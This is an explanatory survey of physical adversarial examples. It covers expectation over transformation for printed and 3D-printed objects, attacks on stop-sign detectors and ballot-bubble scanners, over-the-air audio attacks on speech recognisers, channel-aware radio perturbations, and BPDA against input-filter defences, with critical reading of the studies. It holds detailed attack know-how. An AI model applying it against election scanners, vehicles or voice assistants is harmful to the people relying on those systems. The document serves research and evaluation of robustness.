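A phone held straight above a page is an easy case for the attacker. A car approaching a stop sign sees it from many distances and angles, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation removes most of the threat. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. They used FGSM, its iterative version and L-BFGS, an optimiser that looks for a small successful change. The FGSM budget was 51/255, more than three times the largest that Kurakin and colleagues had printed.

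They printed 100 stop signs on A4 paper, each in one clean and three attacked versions, and photographed them from two distances. Because the printed signs were small, these distances corresponded to several metres on a road. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative FGSM | 29% | 27% |
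| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres but had no visible effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the attacked signs. In one run it detected a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. They concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over recent frames.

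The evidence is weaker at 1.5 metres, where YOLO also missed most of the clean signs. The destruction rates reported for that distance, 82% to 93%, appear to be based on only the 28 clean signs it detected. The experiments also include a counterexample, an attack that became stronger with distance. When the researchers made FGSM perturbations against a separate traffic-sign classifier and tested them on YOLO, its detection rate was 47% at half a metre and 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve from further away.

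More importantly, the study used only naive attacks, which did not account for changes in distance or angle. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and asked whether anyone could construct adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be just a curiosity.

OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) confirmed that naive examples are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. He then produced a cat picture that kept its wrong label across a wide range of sizes and rotations, and when printed.

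### Expectation over transformation

The method behind that picture is EOT, which Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker cannot know which $t$ the camera will apply, but can choose a distribution $T$ of plausible ones, such as rotations of up to 20 degrees combined with small changes of brightness. The attack then maximises the average loss over that distribution:

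$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')), y)\big].$$

For a targeted attack, the log-probability of the target class takes the place of the loss.

PGD needs the gradient of this average. An expectation is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The weights are the probabilities of the different transformations, which do not depend on $x'$, so the gradient can move inside the expectation (provided the loss is smooth enough). The chain rule then gives

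$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[J_t(x')^\top\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z=t(x')}\Big].$$

Nobody can compute this expectation over every possible rotation and lighting condition. The attacker therefore draws $K$ transformations at each step and averages their gradients:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'} L\big(f(t_k(x')), y\big), \qquad t_k \sim T.$$

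On average, $\hat g$ equals the true gradient. Its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Suppose that an image has two pixels, with values 120 and 80, and that three random views of it give these invented gradients:

| View | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Average | +0.23 | −0.27 |

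The gradient for the first pixel is negative in view 3 and positive in the other two views. The average is still positive, so an L-infinity PGD step of two brightness levels raises the first pixel to 122 and lowers the second to 78. The attacker then clips both to the allowed range. This step raises the loss by approximately 1.6 in view 1 and 1.8 in view 2, and lowers it by approximately 0.4 in view 3, for an average gain of about 1.0. If the attacker had used only the gradient from view 3, the step would have lowered both pixels. The loss would have risen by about 0.8 in that view, but the average gain over all three would have been less than 0.1.

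The attacker has to average the gradients before taking the sign. If view 3 had a gradient of −1.2 for the first pixel, the average would be slightly negative and the pixel would go down, even though its gradient is positive in the other two views. A view in which the loss is very sensitive to pixel changes can outweigh several others. With few sampled views, a pixel whose true average gradient is close to zero may also move in the wrong direction by chance.

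The first version of EOT limits the change to the file itself, as ordinary PGD does. For a solid object, the attacker edits the texture, the flat image wrapped around the object's surface, but an observer sees only the object. The expanded 2018 version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* therefore measures the change after the transformation and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \le \epsilon.$$

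Here $d$ is a distance between the two rendered images. A change on the underside of the object uses little of the budget if few views show it. The attacker still acts before $t$, but the budget now applies after $t$, in the model's input space.

In practice, the method turns the limit into a penalty. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(\hat y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big],$$

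where $\hat y$ is the target class and $\lambda$ sets the price of visible change. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of a few texture pixels plus a constant, so the attacker can compute $J_t$ exactly.

### A cat, a turtle and a baseball

Athalye and Sutskever first compared three ways of altering a cat picture so that a classifier would label it "oil filter" at any magnification from one to five times. Ordinary PGD worked only at the original size. An attack on an ensemble of five fixed sizes worked at those sizes but failed at sizes between them, a form of the overfitting that Shin and Song had found with JPEG quality settings. EOT drew new sizes at random throughout the optimisation, and its picture worked across the whole range.

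The 2018 version tested the method on a larger scale, using 1,000 photographs. On average, 96.4% of the randomly rotated, rescaled, shifted and noisy versions of a photograph received the attacker's chosen label. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects seen from any side, the figure was 83.4%. The researchers then had two objects 3D-printed, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each while walking around them. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. In most of the remaining photographs the classifier was still wrong, often choosing a label related to the target, such as a revolver or a holster instead of a rifle.

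These attacks were targeted, with 1,000 possible labels, so 59% is more impressive than it may seem. But two objects are too few to estimate a general success rate for 3D-printed objects, and the viewpoints came from people walking around rather than random sampling.

The turtle showed that changing viewpoints do not protect a classifier, but it left open whether they protect an object detector. A detector chooses its own box around each object, so the position and size of a pattern within the box keep varying. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), the Illinois group returned to the subject and tested stop signs that other researchers had built to survive different viewpoints. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised them.

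Two months later, members of the same group did fool both detectors, including with physical objects, but the attack they describe in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) needed large perturbations. *ShapeShifter* (2018) presents a physical stop-sign attack on Faster R-CNN and notes that a person would probably notice the altered sign. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), posters or stickers on a real stop sign made a detector miss it at varying distances and angles. Lu and colleagues were therefore wrong that a moving camera makes the attack impossible, though it does make the attack much harder to hide, as they argued.

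It is unclear whether attackers would bother to make physical adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that a vandal can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which takes far less expertise than making an adversarial example. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since wind can remove them too.

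### Digital scores and printed scores

In a small experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested the same attacks in digital form and on paper. They repeated the procedure of Kurakin and colleagues with six images, a ResNet-50 and 12 steps of PGD. Their transform-aware attack used the same straight-through form of BPDA as Fardin and colleagues, but at every step they printed the current images, photographed the page and computed the loss on the photograph. The table shows how many of the six images the classifier got right. Without an attack, it got five right in both forms.

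| Budget | Naive, digital | Naive, printed | Aware, digital | Aware, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The naive attack defeated the bare model completely, but at 8/255 the classifier still recognised half of the printed images. Judging those particular files by their digital score would therefore overestimate their danger in print. Testing only those prints would overestimate the protection that printing provides, since an aware attack removes it at the same budget. Testing the aware examples only in digital form would underestimate them. At 2/255 they caused no new errors in the bare model, which already got one image wrong, but the classifier got only two right once they were printed.

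Six images are enough to show that both errors can happen, but not how often they do. Each step used a single photograph, so the experiment does not show whether the final printouts would work from another angle. Xu and colleagues claim that passing the gradient straight back always gives the correct sign, because brightening a pixel in the file brightens the same pixel in the photograph. That holds only if the file and the photograph line up exactly, and they name misaligned crops as a likely reason the printed attack remained weaker than the digital one.

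Later research on voting made much larger comparisons. Scanners in US elections classify each bubble on a paper ballot as blank or filled, and some researchers have proposed using machine learning to do this. An attacker who controlled a ballot printer could add faint noise to a blank bubble so that it counts as a vote. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 attacked bubbles to compare six kinds of attack. They set the main perturbation budgets by asking six election security experts which printed changes were too faint to notice.

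The table compares digital robust accuracy with robust accuracy after printing for three versions of self-tuning PGD. An L1 budget caps the sum of all pixel changes, so the attacker can concentrate them in a few places.

| Classifier | L-infinity, digital → printed | L2, digital → printed | L1, digital → printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.946 | 0.500 → 0.708 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.989 | 0.000 → 0.971 |
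| CaiT | 0.500 → 0.540 | 0.498 → 0.503 | 0.499 → 0.501 |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0.500 → 0.583 | 0.500 → 0.552 | 0.500 → 0.603 |

Half of the test bubbles were blank and half were filled. A score near 0.5 often means that the attack turned every blank bubble into a vote and changed none of the filled ones, which is all this attacker needs. So CaiT, a large transformer network, was about as vulnerable on paper as on screen. Under the L-infinity attack, VGG-16 failed completely on screen but scored perfectly on paper, while the L1 attack still fooled it on 29% of the printed bubbles. A tester who printed only the attack that worked best on screen would have concluded that VGG-16 was safe.

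These printed scores come from naive attacks, which did not account for the printer, the scanner or the neural network that cleaned each scan. The accuracy of 1.000 for the two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, is therefore no evidence that they would withstand a print-aware attacker. It is also higher than their accuracy on unattacked printed bubbles, which was about 0.97. An attack is unlikely to have raised accuracy, so some difference between print runs or test samples probably affected the scores.

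It is still unclear why some perturbations survive printing. Kamal and colleagues measured how closely the printed noise resembled the digital noise, but none of their three measures predicted whether an attack would succeed. One-pixel changes, for example, had the lowest average error after printing but almost no effect on the classifiers.

The earlier study *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes its attacks as "unaware" of print and scan noise. For two of its classifiers, accuracy on printed examples did not fall steadily as the perturbation budget grew. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so this pattern suggests that the attack, not the classifiers' vulnerability, limited the results. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), Acharya, Barnett and colleagues printed 20,000 examples from attackers who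 could not see the classifier's weights, and found an even larger gap between screen and paper. Some of these attackers trained their substitute model on printed and scanned bubbles, which brings part of the print-and-scan process into the attack.

Patches for object detectors similarly weaken when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches reduced average detection confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when inserted digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed.

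### When the assumed conditions are wrong

EOT makes an adversarial example robust only to the transformations in $T$. Suppose an example succeeds on 96% of draws from $T$, and 70% of real photographs look like such draws. The attacker can then count on success in only $0.7 \times 0.96$, or about 67%, of the photographs. The optimisation gives no information about the other 30%, so the true rate could be as high as 97%.

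Making $T$ broader reduces this risk but requires a more visible change, because one pattern has to work in more situations. If $T$ is broad enough, the task becomes impossible. For instance, no example could remain adversarial after a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

The distribution of transformations used for the 3D-printed objects was crude but wide. It included any rotation, multiplied the brightness by anything from 0.5 to 2, and changed each colour channel separately to account for printing errors. By comparison, *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks traffic signs, uses rotations of up to 15 degrees, sizes from 0.9 to 1.1 and brightness factors from 0.8 to 1.2. That size range is much narrower than the change a car's camera records, since a sign's width in the image triples as the car drives from 30 metres away to 10. Cropping and resizing the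 sign would cancel most of that change, but not the loss of detail at a distance.

Distance still affects current attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames of 30 types of patch, photographed in varying light and from different positions. The detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. The patches weakened with distance, as Lu and colleagues predicted, but they did not become harmless at one fixed distance.

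A physical test also needs controls, because a patch may hide an object just by covering it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises earlier studies for showing isolated successes, and compares its own patches with a blank screen and random noise. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which studies decals seen from an aircraft almost directly above, reports that placing any object of similar size produces much of the apparent success against detectors. Its simulated success rate of 12.1% is below the upper bound of 13.3% from its physical test, and the physical sample was too small to establish whether the simulated and physical rates differ.

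## Sound in a room and radio signals

Engineers have good formulas for how a room changes sound and how a radio path changes a signal, while nobody has an exact formula for a printer and a camera. Both channels are close to linear, which means that doubling the input roughly doubles the output, and two signals sent together produce roughly the sum of what each would produce alone. An attacker who knows the channel can therefore compute the gradient through it without a stand-in. But the numbers in the formula change whenever someone moves a microphone or an antenna.

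### A room as a convolution

A microphone picks up the direct sound from a loudspeaker and then, over the next fraction of a second, quieter copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. The *room impulse response* $r$ is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Digital audio is a long series of such clicks with different heights, called samples. Each sample brings its own echoes, and the recording is the sum of them all:

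$$t(x)[n] = (r * x)[n] = \sum_k r[k]\,x[n-k].$$

This sum is a convolution. Suppose that $r$ contains the direct sound at strength 1 and an echo at strength 0.8 that arrives a millisecond later because its path is 34 centimetres longer. A millisecond is half a cycle of a 500 Hz tone, so the echo arrives inverted and leaves only 0.2 of the tone. It is a full cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone, so the direct sound and the echo add up to 1.8. If a perturbation relies on a certain balance between these tones, the room changes that balance ninefold before the sound reaches the recogniser, and the change would be different in another part of the room.

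If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the recording, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[m]} = \sum_k r[k]\,g[m+k].$$

Sample $m$ affects the recording at moment $m$ and again whenever one of its echoes arrives, so its gradient combines all those effects. A naive attacker uses only $g[m]$.

### A speech attack that works only as a file

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech letter by letter. They took 100 recordings from a public collection and chose ten wrong transcriptions for each. They counted an attack as a success only if DeepSpeech's output matched the chosen text exactly.

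The attack used up to 5,000 gradient steps to find a perturbation that made DeepSpeech output the target text, then lowered the permitted loudness and continued until it found no quieter solution. DeepSpeech first converts the waveform into a compact description of its frequencies, and the attack differentiated through that step as well. It was therefore transform-aware for the software preprocessing, but naive for playback in a room because it did not account for how the room changes the sound.

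Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. But the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and even slight random noise could undo them. Surviving such noise required EOT and a perturbation about 10 decibels louder. Surviving MP3 compression required one about 15 decibels louder and the straight-through gradient that other researchers later used for JPEG.

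### The same recogniser over the air

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, put the playback into the optimisation. Their attack on DeepSpeech minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{r,w}\Big[L\big(f(r*(x+B(\delta))+w),\,\hat y\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|\Big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the target phrase and $\lambda$ is the price of a louder perturbation. The filter $B$ keeps only frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which their loudspeaker and microphone distorted least. The impulse response $r$ comes from a collection of 615 recorded in different places, and $w$ is random noise. This is EOT with rooms in place of camera angles.

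They used three target phrases and two four-second music clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a pop song by Owl City. They played the altered clips through a small loudspeaker about half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room. In a second test, they broadcast the clips over FM to a portable radio in the same room. For all six combinations of clip and phrase, they found an example that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase in all ten loudspeaker plays and all ten radio plays. The table shows how much stronger the music was than the perturbation, in decibels, so higher numbers mean a quieter attack.

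| Target phrase | Bach | Owl City |
|---|---|---|
| "hello world" | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| "open the door" | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| "ok google" | 0.2 | 2.6 |

These perturbations are much louder than the digital ones. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of −20 decibels to hide phrases in classical music. That number compares peaks and the table compares average power, so the two are not strictly comparable, but at 0.2 decibels the perturbation has almost as much power as the music. In a listening test with 25 people per example, between 32% and 56% noticed something odd, but nobody made out the phrase.

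The perfect scores also somewhat overstate the attack's reliability. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that had never failed. A version with a true success rate of 80% has only about a 1% chance of succeeding in all twenty of twenty plays, but among 500 candidates a few might do so by luck. The tests also all took place in one room, so they don't show that a single file works in many rooms, which is what the 615 impulse responses were meant to achieve.

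The researchers also tested the attack without some of its components. The filter, the impulse responses and the noise each failed alone. The only pair that worked was the filter with the noise, and for "hello world" the perturbation then had to be more powerful than the music. Adding the impulse responses cut the required power by a factor of about 22 for Bach and 36 for Owl City. An attack can therefore get a phrase across a room without modelling the room, but it has to be much louder.

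### Simulated rooms and real ones

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) shows the effect of the room model more directly. It attacked Wav2Vec2, a newer recogniser, using more than 700 simulated rooms. The simulator treats each reflection as sound from a virtual loudspeaker behind the wall. At every step, the attack summed the gradients from all the rooms. *Imperio* (2019) describes an attack that needs less computation per step, drawing one new impulse response after each batch of steps. Protopopov then removed one part of the simulation at a time and played each resulting file ten times. The word error rate is measured against the attacker's phrase, so lower is better for the attacker.

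| Left out of the optimisation | Exact target phrase | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 10 | 0.09 |
| Loudspeaker and microphone filter | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |
| Random shifts in time | 1 of 10 | 0.24 |
| Rooms | 0 of 10 | 0.87 |

Each row comes from one file, one loudspeaker and one laptop, so the difference between four successes and two could easily be chance. The jump to 0.87 is much harder to attribute to chance. The complete attack took 11.5 hours to compute and still sounded like noise in the recording.

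Attacks optimised in simulated rooms don't always work in real ones. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that an attack optimised over simulated room impulse responses had only minimal success in an actual office. The paper suggests that the simulation was not accurate enough, perhaps because it left out the loudspeaker and microphone. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which perturbs speech to protect the speaker's privacy, uses impulse responses recorded in real rooms instead.

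The channel can also be learned from examples. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that verify a speaker's identity. They trained a neural network on pairs of clean and replayed recordings to simulate how a given loudspeaker and phone would change a sound. Using this simulator with PGD raised the over-the-air success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Their published algorithm is only partly transform-aware. It starts from a simulated replay and uses the simulator to decide when to stop, but it computes the gradient from the speaker model alone, so the gradient doesn't reflect which changes the replay will weaken. Differentiating through the simulator might raise the success rate further.

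Naive attacks on speech recognition can also work when played aloud in a room, at least when the attacker doesn't need a particular phrase. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack made with the researchers' ordinary digital procedure and then played to a phone. The recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, against 7.45% for clean speech played and recorded in the same way. The test used 100 utterances by three speakers, with the phone facing the loudspeaker. Causing wrong words is much easier than producing an exact sentence, because almost any error that remains after the echoes helps the attacker.

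### Two radio paths to one receiver

A radio transmitter encodes data by varying a wave's strength, timing or frequency, and the particular scheme is called its modulation. Some receivers use a neural network to recognise it. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, studied an attacker who tries to fool such a network by transmitting at the same time as the legitimate sender. The receiver gets

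$$z = H_s x + H\delta + n,$$

where $x$ is the sender's signal, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $n$ is noise. Each matrix is diagonal, with one complex number per sample that gives the path's effect on strength and phase (the position of the wave within its cycle).

In the speech attacks, the loudspeaker played the music and the perturbation together, so both went through the same room. In a radio attack, the signal and the perturbation travel along different paths, and the attacker's path determines how the perturbation lines up with the signal. The perturbation budget is a power limit at the attacker's antenna, $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le P$.

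Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the received signal, and let $\dagger$ stand for the conjugate transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns and reverses every phase. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \mathrm{Re}\big(g^\dagger H\delta\big) = \mathrm{Re}\big((H^\dagger g)^\dagger \delta\big).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to $\|H^\dagger g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, which is at most $\sqrt{P}\,\|H^\dagger g\|_2$. The attacker reaches the limit only by pointing $\delta$ in the direction of $H^\dagger g$ and using all the power:

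$$\delta^\star = \sqrt{P}\;\frac{H^\dagger g}{\|H^\dagger g\|_2}.$$

If the path delays a sample's phase by 40 degrees, $H^\dagger$ advances it by 40 degrees before transmission, so the sample arrives with the intended phase. Multiplying by $H^\dagger$ also puts more power into samples that the path carries well. When all values are real, $H^\dagger g$ is the $J_t^\top g$ from the chain rule.

In *channel inversion*, a more obvious idea, the attacker divides each element of $g$ by the gain of its path, so that an exact scaled copy of $g$ arrives. Kim and colleagues call this attack naive, but it does take the channel into account. Its weakness is that it uses most of its power on the elements with the weakest paths. The table uses a gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a power limit of 1.

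| Gains | Attack | Sent | Received | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Naive | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, −0.80) | −0.28 |
| (1, −1) | Aware | (0.60, −0.80) | (0.60, 0.80) | +1.00 |
| (1, 0.1) | Naive | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.08) | +0.42 |
| (1, 0.1) | Inversion | (0.07, 1.00) | (0.07, 0.10) | +0.12 |
| (1, 0.1) | Aware | (0.99, 0.13) | (0.99, 0.01) | +0.61 |

With gains of 1 and −1, the naive perturbation helps the classifier by lowering its loss. Inverting the channel would match the transform-aware attack in this case, since both gains have the same magnitude. With gains of 1 and 0.1, inversion does worse than ignoring the channel, because it puts nearly all of the perturbation into the second sample, where the gain is only 0.1.

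### Accuracy under naive and aware radio attacks

Kim and colleagues tested these attacks in simulation on a convolutional network that distinguishes eleven kinds of modulation from 128 samples at a time. The signal was 10 decibels stronger than the noise. The attacker's path included fading (random changes in strength and phase), loss over distance and the effect of obstacles. The paper plots accuracy against the ratio of perturbation power to noise power, which makes it easier to rank the results than to give exact figures.

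At low perturbation power, the naive attack barely reduced accuracy, while the aware attack, which follows $H^\dagger g$, reduced it substantially. Channel inversion was noticeably weaker than the aware attack, as the example with unequal gains suggests. The strongest attack at most power levels was an untargeted version of the aware attack that recomputes the gradient several times and can cause any error.

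A perturbation made for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both with a single transmission, Kim and colleagues used a weighted sum of $H_i^\dagger g_i$ over the receivers. This joint attack beat the simpler method of making two separate perturbations and mixing them.

### How much an attacker can know about the channel

Those transform-aware attacks assume that the attacker knows $H$ exactly, along with the classifier and the signal at the receiver. They are particularly sensitive to phase errors. If every element of the attacker's estimate is off by an angle $\theta$, the first-order change in loss is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, one wavelength is 12.5 centimetres. If an attacker on a direct path drifts about 3 centimetres farther away without correcting for it, the signal is off by a quarter of a wavelength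 and the first-order effect is zero. At 6 centimetres, the perturbation changes the loss in the wrong direction with almost full strength.

An attacker might know only how such channels are distributed. Averaging over them, as EOT does for rooms, then fails to first order in the standard model of a path with many reflections and no dominant one. Every phase is equally likely in that model, so the average of $H^\dagger g$ is zero and the first-order gradient gives no direction. Kim and colleagues instead drew many simulated channels, computed an aware perturbation for each, and transmitted the first principal component, the direction along which those perturbations vary most.

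This attack did much worse than the one with exact knowledge of the channel. Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. An attacker who knew the exact channel but had only 40 previously recorded signals did better than one who knew the exact signal but only the distribution of channels. At high power, an attack made without knowing the channel or the classifier's architecture was about as weak as the naive one.

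*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier studies of attacks on learned radio systems, only four of which model the path the attacker's signal takes to the receiver. The paper's own method coordinates several attackers, using one neural network to set their transmit power and another to generate the perturbations. Whenever a receiver moves, conventional power allocation has to estimate the channel again and redo the calculations that depend on it, whereas the power network needs only the receivers' new positions. The perturbation network still takes information about the attacker's channel as an input. The paper assumes well-informed attackers to study the worst case.

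An attacker can plausibly know the exact channel to a fixed receiver that also transmits on the same frequency, because a radio path works the same way in both directions and the attacker can measure it by listening to those transmissions. If the receiver never transmits, the attacker has nothing to measure, and if it is in a moving car, any measurement is soon out of date. In those cases it is fairer to assume that the attacker knows only the distribution of channels. The information needed to attack a speech system is easier to get, since room measurements and a rough model of the loudspeaker and microphone are readily available and have been enough for some attacks to work. In both fields an evaluator can still run the attack with the true channel to look for the worst case, and should report the weaker attacker's result separately.

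## Fixed input filters and approximate gradients

An attacker may never learn the exact state of a room or a radio path, but anyone with a software filter's code can run it as often as they like. A filter meant to stop an informed attacker therefore needs some other obstacle, and around 2017 some researchers hoped that a missing derivative would be enough. JPEG happens to lack a useful derivative because it rounds, and other filters were designed to lack one.

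### Filters that block the gradient

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) put five filters in front of ImageNet classifiers. Three were simple: averaging the predictions for 30 random crops, JPEG at quality 75, and *bit-depth reduction*, which rounds every colour value to one of eight levels instead of 256. The other two rebuilt the image.

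*Total variation minimisation* keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for a smooth image that agrees with them. Let $m$ be 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the rest. The filter then solves

$$\min_z\; \|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and $\lambda = 0.03$ sets the price of roughness. Adversarial patterns consist largely of small differences between neighbours, so the smoothing removes much of the pattern, along with some real texture.

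*Image quilting* replaces the entire image with patches from clean photographs. It matches each patch of five by five pixels against a database of a million clean patches, takes the closest match or a random one of the ten closest, and joins the chosen patches along the least visible seams. The attacker can still influence which patches the filter picks.

The attackers in these experiments did not know that a filter existed. The "gray-box" attacker had the classifier's architecture and weights. The "black-box" attacker worked on an ordinary ResNet-50, while the defender used a network retrained on filtered images. Both attacks are naive in the sense used in earlier sections. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defences stopped 60% of the gray-box attacks and 90% of the black-box ones. The table gives gray-box accuracy in percent for changes whose L2 length averages 6% of the image's.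 The CW-L2 attack searches for a small successful change.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | CW-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total variation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

The last row shows a rival defence, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against several models. Guo and colleagues describe their filters as 18 to 24 times more robust to DeepFool than this defence. But the rival has no filter, so the attack on it covered the whole pipeline, while the attacks on the other three left out the filter. This difference probably accounts for most of the gap, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it favours their filters.

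They expected the filters to hold up even against an attacker who knew about them, because a patch lookup is hard to differentiate through and the random choices mean an attack has to work on a whole distribution of images instead of one. They dismissed the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, because an attacker can differentiate it. They left attacks designed against their filters to future work.

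### Three kinds of masked gradient

A defence causes *gradient masking* when it leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and distinguish three kinds.

*Shattered gradients* are gradients that are missing or incorrect. Rounding, patch lookup, and numerical instability can cause them. The term also covers functions that are differentiable everywhere but whose gradients don't lead toward the maximum, like the slope of a small bump that points away from the summit.

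*Stochastic gradients* come from random defences. The filter changes on each run, so a gradient computed from a single random draw can point in a poor direction.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that repeat a computation, feeding each output into the next round. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one Jacobian for each round. If each of 100 rounds shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 0.003% of it remains, and if each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

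Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for shattered gradients and expectation over transformation (EOT) for random ones. BPDA often also helps when a long computation makes gradients vanish or explode, because it avoids differentiating that computation. In that case, the attacker can sometimes instead change variables and search only among images that the filter would leave unchanged.

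### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Let $t$ be the real filter and $s$ a differentiable stand-in for it. Combined with PGD, BPDA repeats these steps:

1. Run the real filter on the current image to get $z = t(x^k)$.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, $g = \nabla_z L(f(z), y)$.
3. Pass it back through the stand-in to get $\hat g = J_s(x^k)^\top g$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step from $x^k$ along $\hat g$ and project back into the budget.

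For a random filter, the attacker repeats the first three steps for several draws and averages the results before updating the input. The final test uses the real filter throughout.

The simplest stand-in is the identity, $s(x) = x$, which turns the third step into $\hat g = g$. The attack then differs from a naive one only in that it computes the gradient at the filtered image.

Athalye and colleagues justify the identity by noting that a filter of this kind should return nearly the image it was given, so its derivative should be close to 1. Taken literally, that does not follow. Rounding to one decimal place changes 0.31 only to 0.3, but its slope there is 0. The argument works better for steps of finite size. Write $t(x) = x + r(x)$, and suppose that the filter never changes a pixel value by more than $\eta$. Then

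$$t(x+\delta) - t(x) = \delta + r(x+\delta) - r(x),$$

so the change that comes out of the filter differs from the one that went in by at most $2\eta$ per value. With $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, the loss rises, to first order, by at least $(\epsilon - 2\eta)\,\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's entries. The identity is therefore a safe stand-in when the budget is more than twice the largest change the filter makes.

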